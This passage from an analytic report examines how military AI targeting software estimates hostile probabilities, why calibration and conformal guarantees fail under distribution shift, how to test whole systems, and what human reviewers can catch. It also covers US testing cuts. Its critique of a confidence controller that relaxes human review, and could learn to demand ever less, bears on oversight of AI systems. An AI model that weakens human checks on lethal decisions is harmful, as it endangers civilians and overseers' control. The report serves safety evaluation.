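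The limit should apply to the risk of misidentifying the target, because an inaccurate weapon can satisfy a limit on wrongful hits. An interceptor that hits only 2% of the time has a 0.8% chance of destroying an airliner at C, so the software would allow the shot. The limit should also cover the whole plan, because 100 independent engagements with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of including at least one mistake.

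A limit protects people only if the probability is calibrated for current conditions. Suppose tracks scored 0.99 were hostile 99% of the time in test data where half of all tracks were hostile. If only one track in 20 is hostile where the force operates now, the probability at that score falls to 84% by Bayes' rule. About 16 of every 100 engagements at that score would then be against tracks that were not hostile, instead of one. The software would still report that every engagement met the limit, because it checks the stated probability.

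Research gives limited reason to expect scores to stay calibrated under distribution shift. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that several popular uncertainty methods become significantly worse calibrated under shift. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that a detector for driving scenes was overconfident even on data like its training data until the researchers corrected its scores.

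The broadest recent comparison is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), for which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different location. Combining several models helped, as did starting from a large pretrained one. Newer methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simple rescaling, and better calibration under shift often made calibration worse in the original conditions. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower calibration error than most rival methods, but on artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results from synthetic shifts may not hold for realistic ones.

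To show with 95% confidence that a model meets a 1% error limit, an evaluator needs about 300 labelled tracks that come from current conditions and passed a threshold fixed in advance, and the model must have identified all of them correctly. If it misidentified one, the evaluator needs about 470. A force without such tracks cannot show that its model meets the limit.

### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation replaces each uncertain input with a range and chooses the plan whose worst result within those ranges is best. Staff might put the probability that track C is hostile at between 0.4 and 0.8. A hit is then worth −58.4 at the bottom of the range and −16.8 at the top, so the chosen plan is to hold fire.

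The table applies three of the remedies to C and to the previous section's example of overconfidence, a track scored 0.97 although only 85% of such tracks are hostile.

| Remedy | Track C, probability 0.6 | Track scored 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the probability | Hold fire (a hit is worth −37.6) | Fire (+0.88) |
| 1% limit on wrong identification | Hold fire (40% risk) | Hold fire (3% stated risk) |
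| Robust optimisation | Hold fire (−58.4 at worst, range 0.4 to 0.8) | Hold fire (−11.6 at worst, range 0.85 to 0.99) |

All three correct the mistake that the label caused. The limit and the range also prevent a bad shot at the other track. But if the model gave an airliner a score of 0.995 and staff allowed a range of only 0.99 to 0.999, all three would recommend firing.

The result also depends on which inputs staff treat as uncertain. Suppose the software treats the label "hostile" as certain and allows only for C being more dangerous than it seems, with a value between 4 and 12. The optimiser then plans for the worst case, 12, and sends two interceptors at C. The plan is called "robust" because it covers the worst value in the range, but it does not account for the chance that C is an airliner. A reviewer who sees "robust" in a vendor's document should ask for the list of ranges and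 check that it includes identity. Very wide ranges, however, can lead the software to reject nearly every engagement, including those needed to stop real missiles.

### Training the model on the cost of the decision

Decision-focused learning trains the predictive model by scoring each prediction on the decision it leads to. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines the loss as how much worse the optimiser's decision is than the best decision in hindsight, judged by the true values of what the model predicted.

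Suppose a model gives one track a hostile probability of 0.3 when the right figure is 0.1, and gives a second track 0.97 when the right figure is 0.93. The squared error, a common training measure, is 0.04 for the first track and 0.0016 for the second, so ordinary training would put more weight on correcting the first. With the airliner's values, however, the first error is harmless because the optimiser would hold fire at either 0.1 or 0.3. The second error takes the track past the break-even probability of 0.96, so the optimiser fires, and each hit loses 3.28 on average.

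Training on this loss directly is difficult because the optimiser's choice changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to a prediction usually leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't show how to improve the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a smoother substitute called SPO+. In their route-planning experiments, its advantage grew as the form of the prediction model became less suited to the data. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, found the same pattern using a simple linear model to choose routes across a grid. When the true relationship was only mildly curved, the routes were 0.14% worse than the best ones with ordinary training and 0.12% worse with SPO+. When it was strongly curved, the figures were 15.4% and 4.4%. Liu adds that if the model has the right form, ordinary training can make better use of the same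 data.

Decision-focused training works less well when the constraints change after training, as they do in targeting whenever a no-fire area moves or stocks run low. Lee and colleagues tested this on three tasks. When they swapped the start and end of the routes in one task, existing decision-focused methods did much worse, which suggests that the models had memorised good routes without learning how to score each road. Ordinary training held up best on that task and on a portfolio task, but not on the third, where they tightened a capacity limit. *3D-Learning* (2026), a study of computing and communication networks, reports similar trouble with unfamiliar data and proposes training against the worst case within a set of plausible distributions. As with the robust method, choosing that set is a problem.

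Targeting adds two more obstacles. First, training needs data on the actual consequences of past decisions, but a force often does not know whom a strike harmed. Second, the trained model's outputs may no longer be probabilities. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe their method as making "better" wrong predictions that lead the optimiser to good solutions. A lawyer who applied a 1% limit to such a number would be treating it as a measure of how certain the identification is, when it also reflects the values someone assigned to the targets. An evaluator should ask whether developers trained the score in this way and, if so, require a separate calibrated probability for review.

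### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives each object a set of possible labels instead of one. Suppose developers keep 99 labelled tracks out of training. For each track, they subtract the probability that the model gave the correct label from 1. To get sets that include the correct label 90% of the time, they sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If that result is 0.75, the set for any new track includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. Track C, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, gets the set "hostile or airliner", so software that fires only when "hostile" is the single label in the set holds fire.

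The 90% guarantee is an average over all tracks, so it does not apply to C in particular. It would still hold if most of the 99 tracks were easy to identify, in which case the 90th result might be 0.45. The set would then include only labels with a probability of at least 0.55, so C would get the single label "hostile" and the same software would fire.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, measured this problem on pictures of seven skin conditions. The sets met their coverage target overall, but they contained the correct label too often for ordinary moles and too seldom for melanoma, the dangerous cancer. A targeting model could likewise meet its coverage target for lorries and miss it for ambulances. The method is also of little use when there are only two labels. A 90% guarantee can be met if 80% of sets contain only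 the correct label, 10% only the wrong one and 10% both. It can also be met if 90% contain both labels and 10% only the wrong one, in which case every set with one label is wrong.

The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says this assumption is violated all too often. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested a tissue classifier on images from clinics that had supplied none of its training data, coverage fell below the target. The guarantee also failed when label frequencies changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls when more cases come from a group that is hard for the model to classify.

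The size of the drop is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks that went through the same disruption in the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard shift detectors flagged a shift in all eight but gave almost no indication of which would fail badly. In the worst failures, the models became more confident as their predictions became wrong. The data were tables of business records, so the percentages can't be applied to image detectors, but the study is a good reason not to treat a shift alarm as a measure of how badly a model will fail.

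Some methods adjust the sets using unlabelled data from the new setting. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost coverage this way, but the sets became larger. In targeting, larger sets would leave more cases that the software cannot settle alone.

### Abstention and referral to a person

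A model abstains when it gives no answer because its confidence is below a chosen threshold, and the system can then refer the case to a person. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification, which is designed for this purpose, over selecting conformal sets that contain one label. Developers use labelled data to find a threshold above which the model's accuracy will reach a target, with a stated level of statistical confidence. In the tissue tests, 10,000 labelled images supported a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did. Raising the threshold too far lowered the guaranteed accuracy because too few labelled cases remained above it.

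Abstention reduces errors on cases where the model is uncertain, but people have to review those cases. If software refers 300 tracks an hour and each takes five minutes, the force needs 25 people reviewing full-time. If it has only ten, someone will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold so that fewer tracks are referred. Developers also need to decide what happens to a track while it waits. For a proposed strike on a building, an unanswered referral can mean no strike. For a track that may be a missile, waiting can also get people killed, so a commander should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

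Referring uncertain cases to a person helps only if that person can add information, such as data from another sensor or a reply to a radio call to the aircraft. It doesn't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, because the software never refers those cases.

### The confidence controller

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose a more elaborate form of referral. The authors worked at the US Army War College, and West Point, the US Military Academy, hosts their undated paper, which appears to date from about 2022. Their controller takes the model's confidence in a target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial, and decides how many stages a person must verify:

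| Human involvement | What people verify |
|---|---|
| Maximum | The output of every stage |
| Moderate | The final authorisation, plus any classification or risk assessment that misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | The final authorisation only |

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", while a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate". This activates four rules at a strength of 0.25 each. Each rule assigns minimum, moderate or maximum involvement. The software scores these as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the scores. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

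The case for the controller is strongest in a large war. Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that threaten friendly troops and may soon move. If an analyst must inspect every detection, a queue forms, and the delay can lead to deaths. A fixed rule is also the same in open desert and a crowded city, whereas a commander could turn the dial down where civilians are near. Commanders already make such judgements. The dial records them, and a person still authorises every strike.

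The objection is that the controller relaxes review when a model is confidently wrong. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. Yet they treat its softmax score as a probability, and their two-input design does not measure how far an image is from the training data. The Air Force program estimated its own success at 90% when it was right about 25% of the time. If it produced 100 detections with a confidence of 90 and the commander's risk tolerance was high, the controller would set human involvement to the minimum. About 75 wrong identifications would then reach the final authoriser without anyone having checked the image at the detection stage.

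The objection rules out using confidence alone to remove checks, but it does not refute the argument about queues. The design allows for more inputs, and it would be sensible to add an estimate of how much relevant training data the model had. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to search some raw images for missed targets without prompts from the model. It would also help if analysts inspected a random sample of high-confidence detections. If 75% of those detections were wrong, checking five would reveal at least one error more than 99.9% of the time. If 15% were wrong, checking 20 would do so about 96% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose a failing model, but it will miss most isolated errors.

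The paper reports no experiment. It suggests that a later version of the controller could learn how much checking to require based on whether people had to correct its past decisions. That version would count an unreviewed error as a success, so less review could lead it to require even less.

### Checks that do not rely on the model

Some checks work however confident the model is, because they use information the model did not produce. The simplest is a date on every piece of evidence. If one launcher in four moves each day, as in the earlier example, an identification with a probability of 0.82 falls to 0.46 after two days. Software can lower the probability automatically as the evidence ages, or set a maximum age, which might be hours for a vehicle and months for the use of a building. When a record expires, the system should mark the fact as unknown and request a new observation. Such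 a rule could have prompted another look at the school in Minab, if the record in use was older than the wall separating the school from the naval compound.

Records that protect people should not expire automatically. If a hospital's entry on the no-strike list lapsed after six months, the software would begin to treat the building as an ordinary site. The entry should remain in force until a person has confirmed that the hospital has closed or moved. A record that a building is empty, however, should expire quickly, because families can return within hours.

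The age of the data also matters in systems that check fire missions. According to Lowrance and colleagues, the Army's artillery software can check a mission against airspace and fire-control measures, but leaders usually confirm the result with other staff, probably because they doubt that the system's information is current. If the software showed when each measure was last updated, leaders could call only about those that might be out of date.

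Requiring independent sources guards against false agreement, which arises when several records repeat one detection. A system can store the origin of each item and count origins instead of reports. It can also require at least one source whose author had not seen the model's output. Devitt and colleagues argue that evidence should be diverse as well as independent, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the risk to civilians. They propose a shared network through which aid agencies, armed forces and others could report protected places and update those reports, with a lasting record of who sent what. The network is a concept, and it would face practical difficulties because communications often fail in war and an enemy may send false reports. Independent sources can also make the same mistake, as when a decoy fools both a camera and an observer.

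The no-strike list works best as a hard constraint that the software applies before the optimiser starts. The check must allow for errors in position. If a target's coordinates may be wrong by up to 80 metres and the list protects everything within 200 metres of a clinic, the software should block any target whose recorded position is within 280 metres of the clinic. It should also block the strike if it cannot access the list, since a failed search would otherwise look the same as one that found nothing.

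A hard constraint covers only the places on the list. Devitt and colleagues note that medical teams may work in tents or in buildings that were never hospitals, and cite the UN Secretary-General's call for armed forces to map medical staff and vehicles as well as facilities and to update the information regularly. Even a current list does not help if people can attack without consulting it, so every strike order has to be checked against it, including urgent orders to protect troops under fire.

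## Testing the whole system before it is used

A targeting system can recommend attacks on the wrong things even if its vendor has evidence that the recognition model is accurate, the optimiser finds the best plan and trained reviewers catch mistakes. An evaluator therefore has to test the assembled system, with the people who will operate it, under the conditions they will face.

### Why good component scores are not enough

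Some faults appear only when two components are used together. In a hypothetical case, a recognition model logs a vehicle at 15:00 local time, which is three hours ahead of Universal Time, but the planning software reads this as 15:00 Universal Time. At 20:00 local time the record is five hours old, but the software calculates its age as two hours. The software is meant to reject evidence more than four hours old, so it wrongly accepts the record. Both programs would pass separate tests, because the model logs the correct local time and the planning software applies its limit correctly to the time it receives.

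Separate tests also tend to use different conditions. If developers test the model on night images and the reviewers on daytime ones, nobody learns how reviewers handle the model's mistakes on night images. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

### An evaluation in order

Developmental testing checks a system while engineers are still building it, and operational testing checks it with typical users in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense gives guidance on both in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). In *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024), MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, starts with the data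 and component results, moves on to the model inside the full system, and then assesses how well users and software work together. A targeting system needs testing in the same order, with some additions.

Before the test, the evaluator should write down the conditions of use, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. An evaluator who sets the acceptable number afterwards can choose one that the system has already met. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose claims-based assurance, in which developers make explicit claims about a system and support each with evidence. For example, a developer might claim that in open country between May and September, with a named sensor and two reviewers handling up to 20 candidates an hour, the system wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 candidates. Because the claim states its conditions, a commander can see that it does not cover use in a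 city in winter.

Component tests come next because they find faults with little effort. They include the checks on precision, calibration and optimiser performance described earlier, and they should use data that the vendor has not seen. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that, under US government guidance, agencies should test a proposed AI system before awarding the contract, use separate test data, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. Agencies have struggled to do this, partly because AI systems vary widely.

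The evaluator then joins the parts and runs complete cases, from raw sensor data to an approved or rejected strike, with real operators, screens and databases. The evaluator scores each final decision against the truth and keeps the output of every stage to trace failures. A second group of operators should work through comparable cases without the software, to show whether people make fewer mistakes with it.

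Most test cases will contain no serious error, so the evaluator also injects some and records who or what stops them:

| Injected error | Safe response |
|---|---|
| A crane lorry labelled "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.95 | A reviewer checks the image and rejects the label |
| Coordinates moved by 300 metres | The software or a reviewer notices that the position and the image disagree |
| A clinic deleted from the no-strike list but named in an aid agency's report | Someone finds the report and stops the strike |
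| The no-strike list made unavailable | The software blocks the strike |
| One report copied into three databases | The software counts one source |

If the software stops 150 of 200 injected errors and reviewers stop another 30, the remaining 20 are approved, an escape rate of 10%. If errors like these occur in 2% of real candidates, about 2 candidates in 1,000 will be wrongly approved.

A test that allows ten minutes per target is poor evidence for a targeting cell that hopes to make a thousand decisions an hour, so the evaluator repeats the exercise at the pace expected in war. If 50 of the 200 errors escape when reviewers have one minute per case instead of ten, the estimated error rate after review rises from 2 to 5 in 1,000. By increasing the pace in steps, the evaluator can find the point at which the system no longer meets its limit, which should be stated in the conditions of use.

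These tests have to be repeated after an update to a model or its data, because a better component can make the whole system worse. Suppose the old recognition model flagged 400 vehicles a day at a threshold of 0.9, and 20 of the flags were wrong. A new model separates launchers from lorries more accurately but gives higher scores to everything, so at the same threshold it flags 700 vehicles, 70 of them wrongly. Reviewers who had time to check 400 flags now have to check 700. Raising the threshold would solve the problem, but a test of the new model alone might not show that the threshold needed to change.

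Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, recommend testing a system from the start of its life onward rather than only once. For a small update, an evaluator can first replay stored cases automatically and compare the outputs from before and after the update. If the system's recommendations change, operators need to take part in a new test.

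### How many trials a rare failure needs

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. After 100 trials without a failure the bound is about 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and more if any of them fail:

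| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Someone who adds trials after each failure, and stops when the result looks good enough, has more than a 5% chance of passing a system that exceeds the limit. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one-tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, so a single failure does not prove that a system is bad. A larger test that permits a few failures is less likely to reject a good system.

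American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days of the war with Iran, according to Pentagon data cited in War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. If only one strike in 1,000 were wrongful, a campaign of that size would still include about 13.

The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all the cases in the test. If 3,000 trials include only 30 ambulances and the system handles all of them correctly, the bound on the error rate for ambulances is about 10%. An evaluator who wants a strict limit for ambulances needs thousands of trials with ambulances, however rare they are on the battlefield.

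At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials would take one team 500 hours. Injecting errors reduces the number of trials needed. If the software makes no errors in 150 ordinary cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 2%. If operators then stop all of 60 injected errors, the upper bound on the share of errors they miss is about 5%. Multiplying the two gives a combined bound of 1 in 1,000 after 210 trials, although the confidence falls to about 90% because both bounds have to hold. The calculation assumes that operators stop real errors as often as injected ones. Evaluators can inject only the errors that somebody has thought of, and operators may miss the others more often. This method is useful for an early estimate, but it provides weaker evidence than 3,000 complete trials.

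### Why simulated and reused cases weaken the bound

Frames from the same video tend to give similar results, so 3,000 images made up of 100 frames from each of 30 videos provide fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If the system gets either every frame of a video right or every frame wrong, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation between results from the same video is 0.1, a standard correction divides the 3,000 images by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves about 275 independent trials and a bound of about 1.1%. The same problem applies to operators, because 3,000 cases reviewed by one team give little information about other teams.

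A simulation can generate any number of cases, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated cases. If 2% of real cases involve a kind of glare that the simulator leaves out, and the system fails on half of them, its real failure rate is at least 1%. It could still complete 3,000 simulated trials without a failure, and running a million more would not reveal the problem because none of them would include the glare.

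The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) says that digital models must be coupled with live data collection to validate them and keep them realistic. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, reports that a lack of high-fidelity simulators and operational data makes it hard to transfer military reinforcement learning to the real world. Simulation is better suited to finding failures than to ruling them out. Evaluators can use it to test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and developers can then investigate any failures.

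Test cases become less informative as developers use them to improve the system. Suppose a system fails 10 of 3,000 cases, the developers correct those 10 failures, and the system then passes all 3,000. The second result shows that the corrections worked on those cases, but it does not support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, because the developers changed the system to pass them. The optimiser's curse also applies if developers use the same test only to choose the best-scoring version. An evaluator should keep a sealed set of cases for the final test and replace it once its results have influenced the design.

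New test cases can be hard to get. According to a War on the Rocks commentary, vendor contracts often deny the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Similar restrictions could prevent evaluators from building new tests from recent mistakes.

### The legal review of new weapons

Test results also matter in the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. For a system that relies on a recognition model, the last question is hard to answer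 without measured error rates for the expected conditions.

States conduct their own reviews and do not have to publish them. A favourable review covers the weapon's expected use, and commanders must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

The treaty binds the more than 170 states that are party to it, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that every state arguably has to assess new weapons, since it cannot otherwise be sure of using only lawful ones. It is disputed whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires such reviews. The United States has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974, and Directive 3000.09 adds testing and review requirements for weapons with autonomous functions.

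Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support software. On the narrow view, software that only informs a person is not a weapon, because it causes no damage itself. Staff also plan attacks with maps, radios and spreadsheets, and nobody expects a legal review of each one. On the broader view, "means or method of warfare" must cover more than weapons, and it includes software that nominates targets or matches them to munitions, because such software helps to determine how a force fights and whom it attacks.

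The broader view seems stronger for software that proposes targets or attacks than for a program that only displays reports, because an error in a proposal can lead directly to an unlawful strike. One product may do both, so a reviewer should look at each function rather than the product's label. A state that accepts the narrow view can still review the software voluntarily, and has good reason to, because its commanders have to take feasible precautions whatever the software's legal category.

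Updates complicate the review. Lawyers generally expect a new review when a modification changes a weapon's function or effects, but retraining can change what a model recognises while leaving its name, screen and stated purpose the same. An armed force could have the lawyer approve a system only within measured limits and require a new review whenever test results after an update fall outside them.

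### Test capacity in the United States

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to oversee operational testing independently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support in a Department of Defense memo dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good systems, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

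The initial cut removed about two-thirds or three-quarters of the office's posts, depending on which starting figure is used. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists posts that add up to 89 before the memo, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126.

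The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office removed some programmes because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. Still, the remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some outside their expertise. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle-tier route, which the Pentagon uses to field systems quickly. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

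GAO concluded that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Military Times points out that the audit identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty system had reached troops undetected. Fewer testers tend to find fewer faults, so the lack of a confirmed case is only limited reassurance.

Outsiders also have less information. In a letter of 12 August 2026, members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website by the end of July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays a report by Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine the published details into a map of American weaknesses. That risk is plausible, but it justifies withholding particular details better than it justifies removing 25 years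 of reports. The members also noted that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to perform its legal duties.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for AI across the department and was to take over oversight of Maven in 2026. The tasks of its Responsible AI Division include rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts to put the department's principles into practice were incomplete in April. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

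GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some for target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. Identifying risks is not necessarily a bad sign, because that is part of the purpose of testing. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because evaluators need to know that a system has changed before they can retest it. Ten projects is a small sample given that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

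Military benchmarks are also scarce. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or versions. The War on the Rocks commentary says the department relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent infrastructure to measure whether Maven has improved since the 2024 comparison with human analysts. It adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered standard testing methods but provided no funding and put no office in charge of assurance. Commercial benchmarks are a poor substitute, because a high score on general questions shows little about how a model handles conflicting reports on a building.

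### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the Department of War's AI strategy, issued in January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race and argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists testing and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring rules, among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and lets a new board waive requirements that are not set by law. He also wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy orders measures of speed, use and effect on missions, but the only benchmarks it orders for the models themselves are for "objectivity", meaning truthful answers free of ideological tuning.

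Hegseth had explained the trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because troops who wait years for a perfect system have to fight with the old one, and a model trained before a war may need changes within days, as Maven's developers found in Ukraine. Some delays have little to do with testing whether a system is accurate. According to War on the Rocks, a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, a pace suited to systems that rarely change.

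But faster fielding reduces operational risk only if the new system performs better than the old one, and commanders need a test to know whether it does. Skipping the test may not even speed up adoption, because operators stop using software they do not trust, as special operators in Somalia did with an early version of Maven.

Testing can be made faster. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports an earlier GAO finding that Pentagon policies did not fully reflect practices such as involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting user feedback throughout. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) want to combine new tools with experienced testers. They were the last two Senate-confirmed directors of DOT&E before the cuts, so they know the office and are also attached to it. Mikolic-Torreira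 and Probasco, who favour rapid adoption, recommend funding data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands.

A serious test can fit within a 30-day deadline. Three teams working eight hours a day could complete 3,000 ten-minute trials in about three weeks if someone had already prepared fresh cases with known answers. The Pentagon now authorises eight AI vendors on its most highly classified networks. If a command used a model from each in targeting, and each vendor released four updates a year, testing every update in full would require 96,000 trials a year.

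## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Human approval of a strike protects civilians only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it. Armed forces and vendors usually answer critics of a targeting system by saying that a person approves every strike. How often reviewers catch and stop wrong recommendations depends on their working conditions as well as their training.

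### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine the evidence, some evidence that the software did not produce, access to the options the software rejected, the skill to judge what is on the screen, and the authority to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. At the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, 20 reviewers would each have 72 seconds per decision. If a reviewer takes 20 seconds to read the record, 30 to open a recent image and 15 to check the no-strike list, seven seconds remain for thinking. If reviews average 90 seconds, the team clears 800 an hour and the backlog grows by 200 every hour. At ten minutes per review, the force would need 167 reviewers to keep up.

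Reviewers can spend more time on some recommendations than on others. If they could set aside 900 of the recommendations after 20 seconds each, they would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. This is reasonable as long as the quick look can lead only to rejection or further study. If it can also lead to approval, some strikes will go ahead after only 20 seconds of review.

Reviewers sometimes have little time because the target may move. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson describes how American staff told Ukraine about what they believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. If the review had taken longer, they might have lost the target. When reviewers are short of time because there are too many recommendations, however, a commander can give them more time by adding reviewers or accepting fewer recommendations.

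Which mistakes a reviewer can find depends on what evidence they have besides the model's output. Someone who sees only the image with the model's box on it may notice that a "launcher" is plainly a bus, but may not recognise a crane lorry that looks much like a launcher from above. They can't tell that the image is a week old or that the coordinates are wrong.

Reviewers' skill matters most where the model is weakest. Manson says that practised drone screeners can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, a difference that may come down to three pixels. Early Maven algorithms could not do this, and Microsoft at one point reduced its classes to "people" and "vehicles". A reviewer shown a box labelled "person" still has to distinguish a fighter from a child unaided. A force that replaces experienced screeners with fewer, less practised ones may lose the ability to make that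 distinction.

A reviewer's formal authority to refuse a recommendation can mean little if refusing is much more work than approving. Suppose approval takes one click, while each refusal requires a written explanation that takes five minutes. A reviewer who gets 50 recommendations an hour and refuses ten of them spends 50 minutes writing and has 15 seconds for each of the other 40. An evaluator should measure how long each choice takes and ask whether anyone has faced consequences for refusing.

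### What review does to precision

The model in the earlier example flagged 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, which gave it a precision of 15%. Suppose reviewers keep 95% of the true flags:

| Share of false flags rejected | True flags left | False flags left | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 40% | 85.5 | 297 | 22% |
| 80% | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |
| 98% | 85.5 | about 10 | 90% |

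Reviewers who reject 80% of false flags and keep 95% of true ones remove most of the errors, but if they start with 90 true flags for every 495 false ones, more than half of the vehicles they approve are still civilian. Review multiplies the odds that a flag is true by the share of true flags kept divided by the share of false flags let through. That factor is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for these reviewers, and only about 1.6 for those who reject 40% of false flags. Both are below the 5.5 needed to bring the odds to even.

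Improving the model can raise precision as much as near-perfect review. If developers cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% without losing sensitivity, the model produces about 50 false flags, and reviewers who reject 80% of them reach a precision of 90%. With the original model, reviewers would have to reject 98% of the false flags to reach the same precision.

A second, equally good reviewer can also raise precision from 46% to about 80% if the two work from different evidence and make independent mistakes. If both look at the same image and make the same mistakes, precision stays at 46%, even though the record contains two approvals.

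Reviewers can't recover the ten military vehicles that the model missed, and they wrongly reject another four or five that it found. In an air-defence system, missing a target or wrongly rejecting one could let a missile through, so an evaluator should record both kinds of mistake.

### Experiments on automation bias

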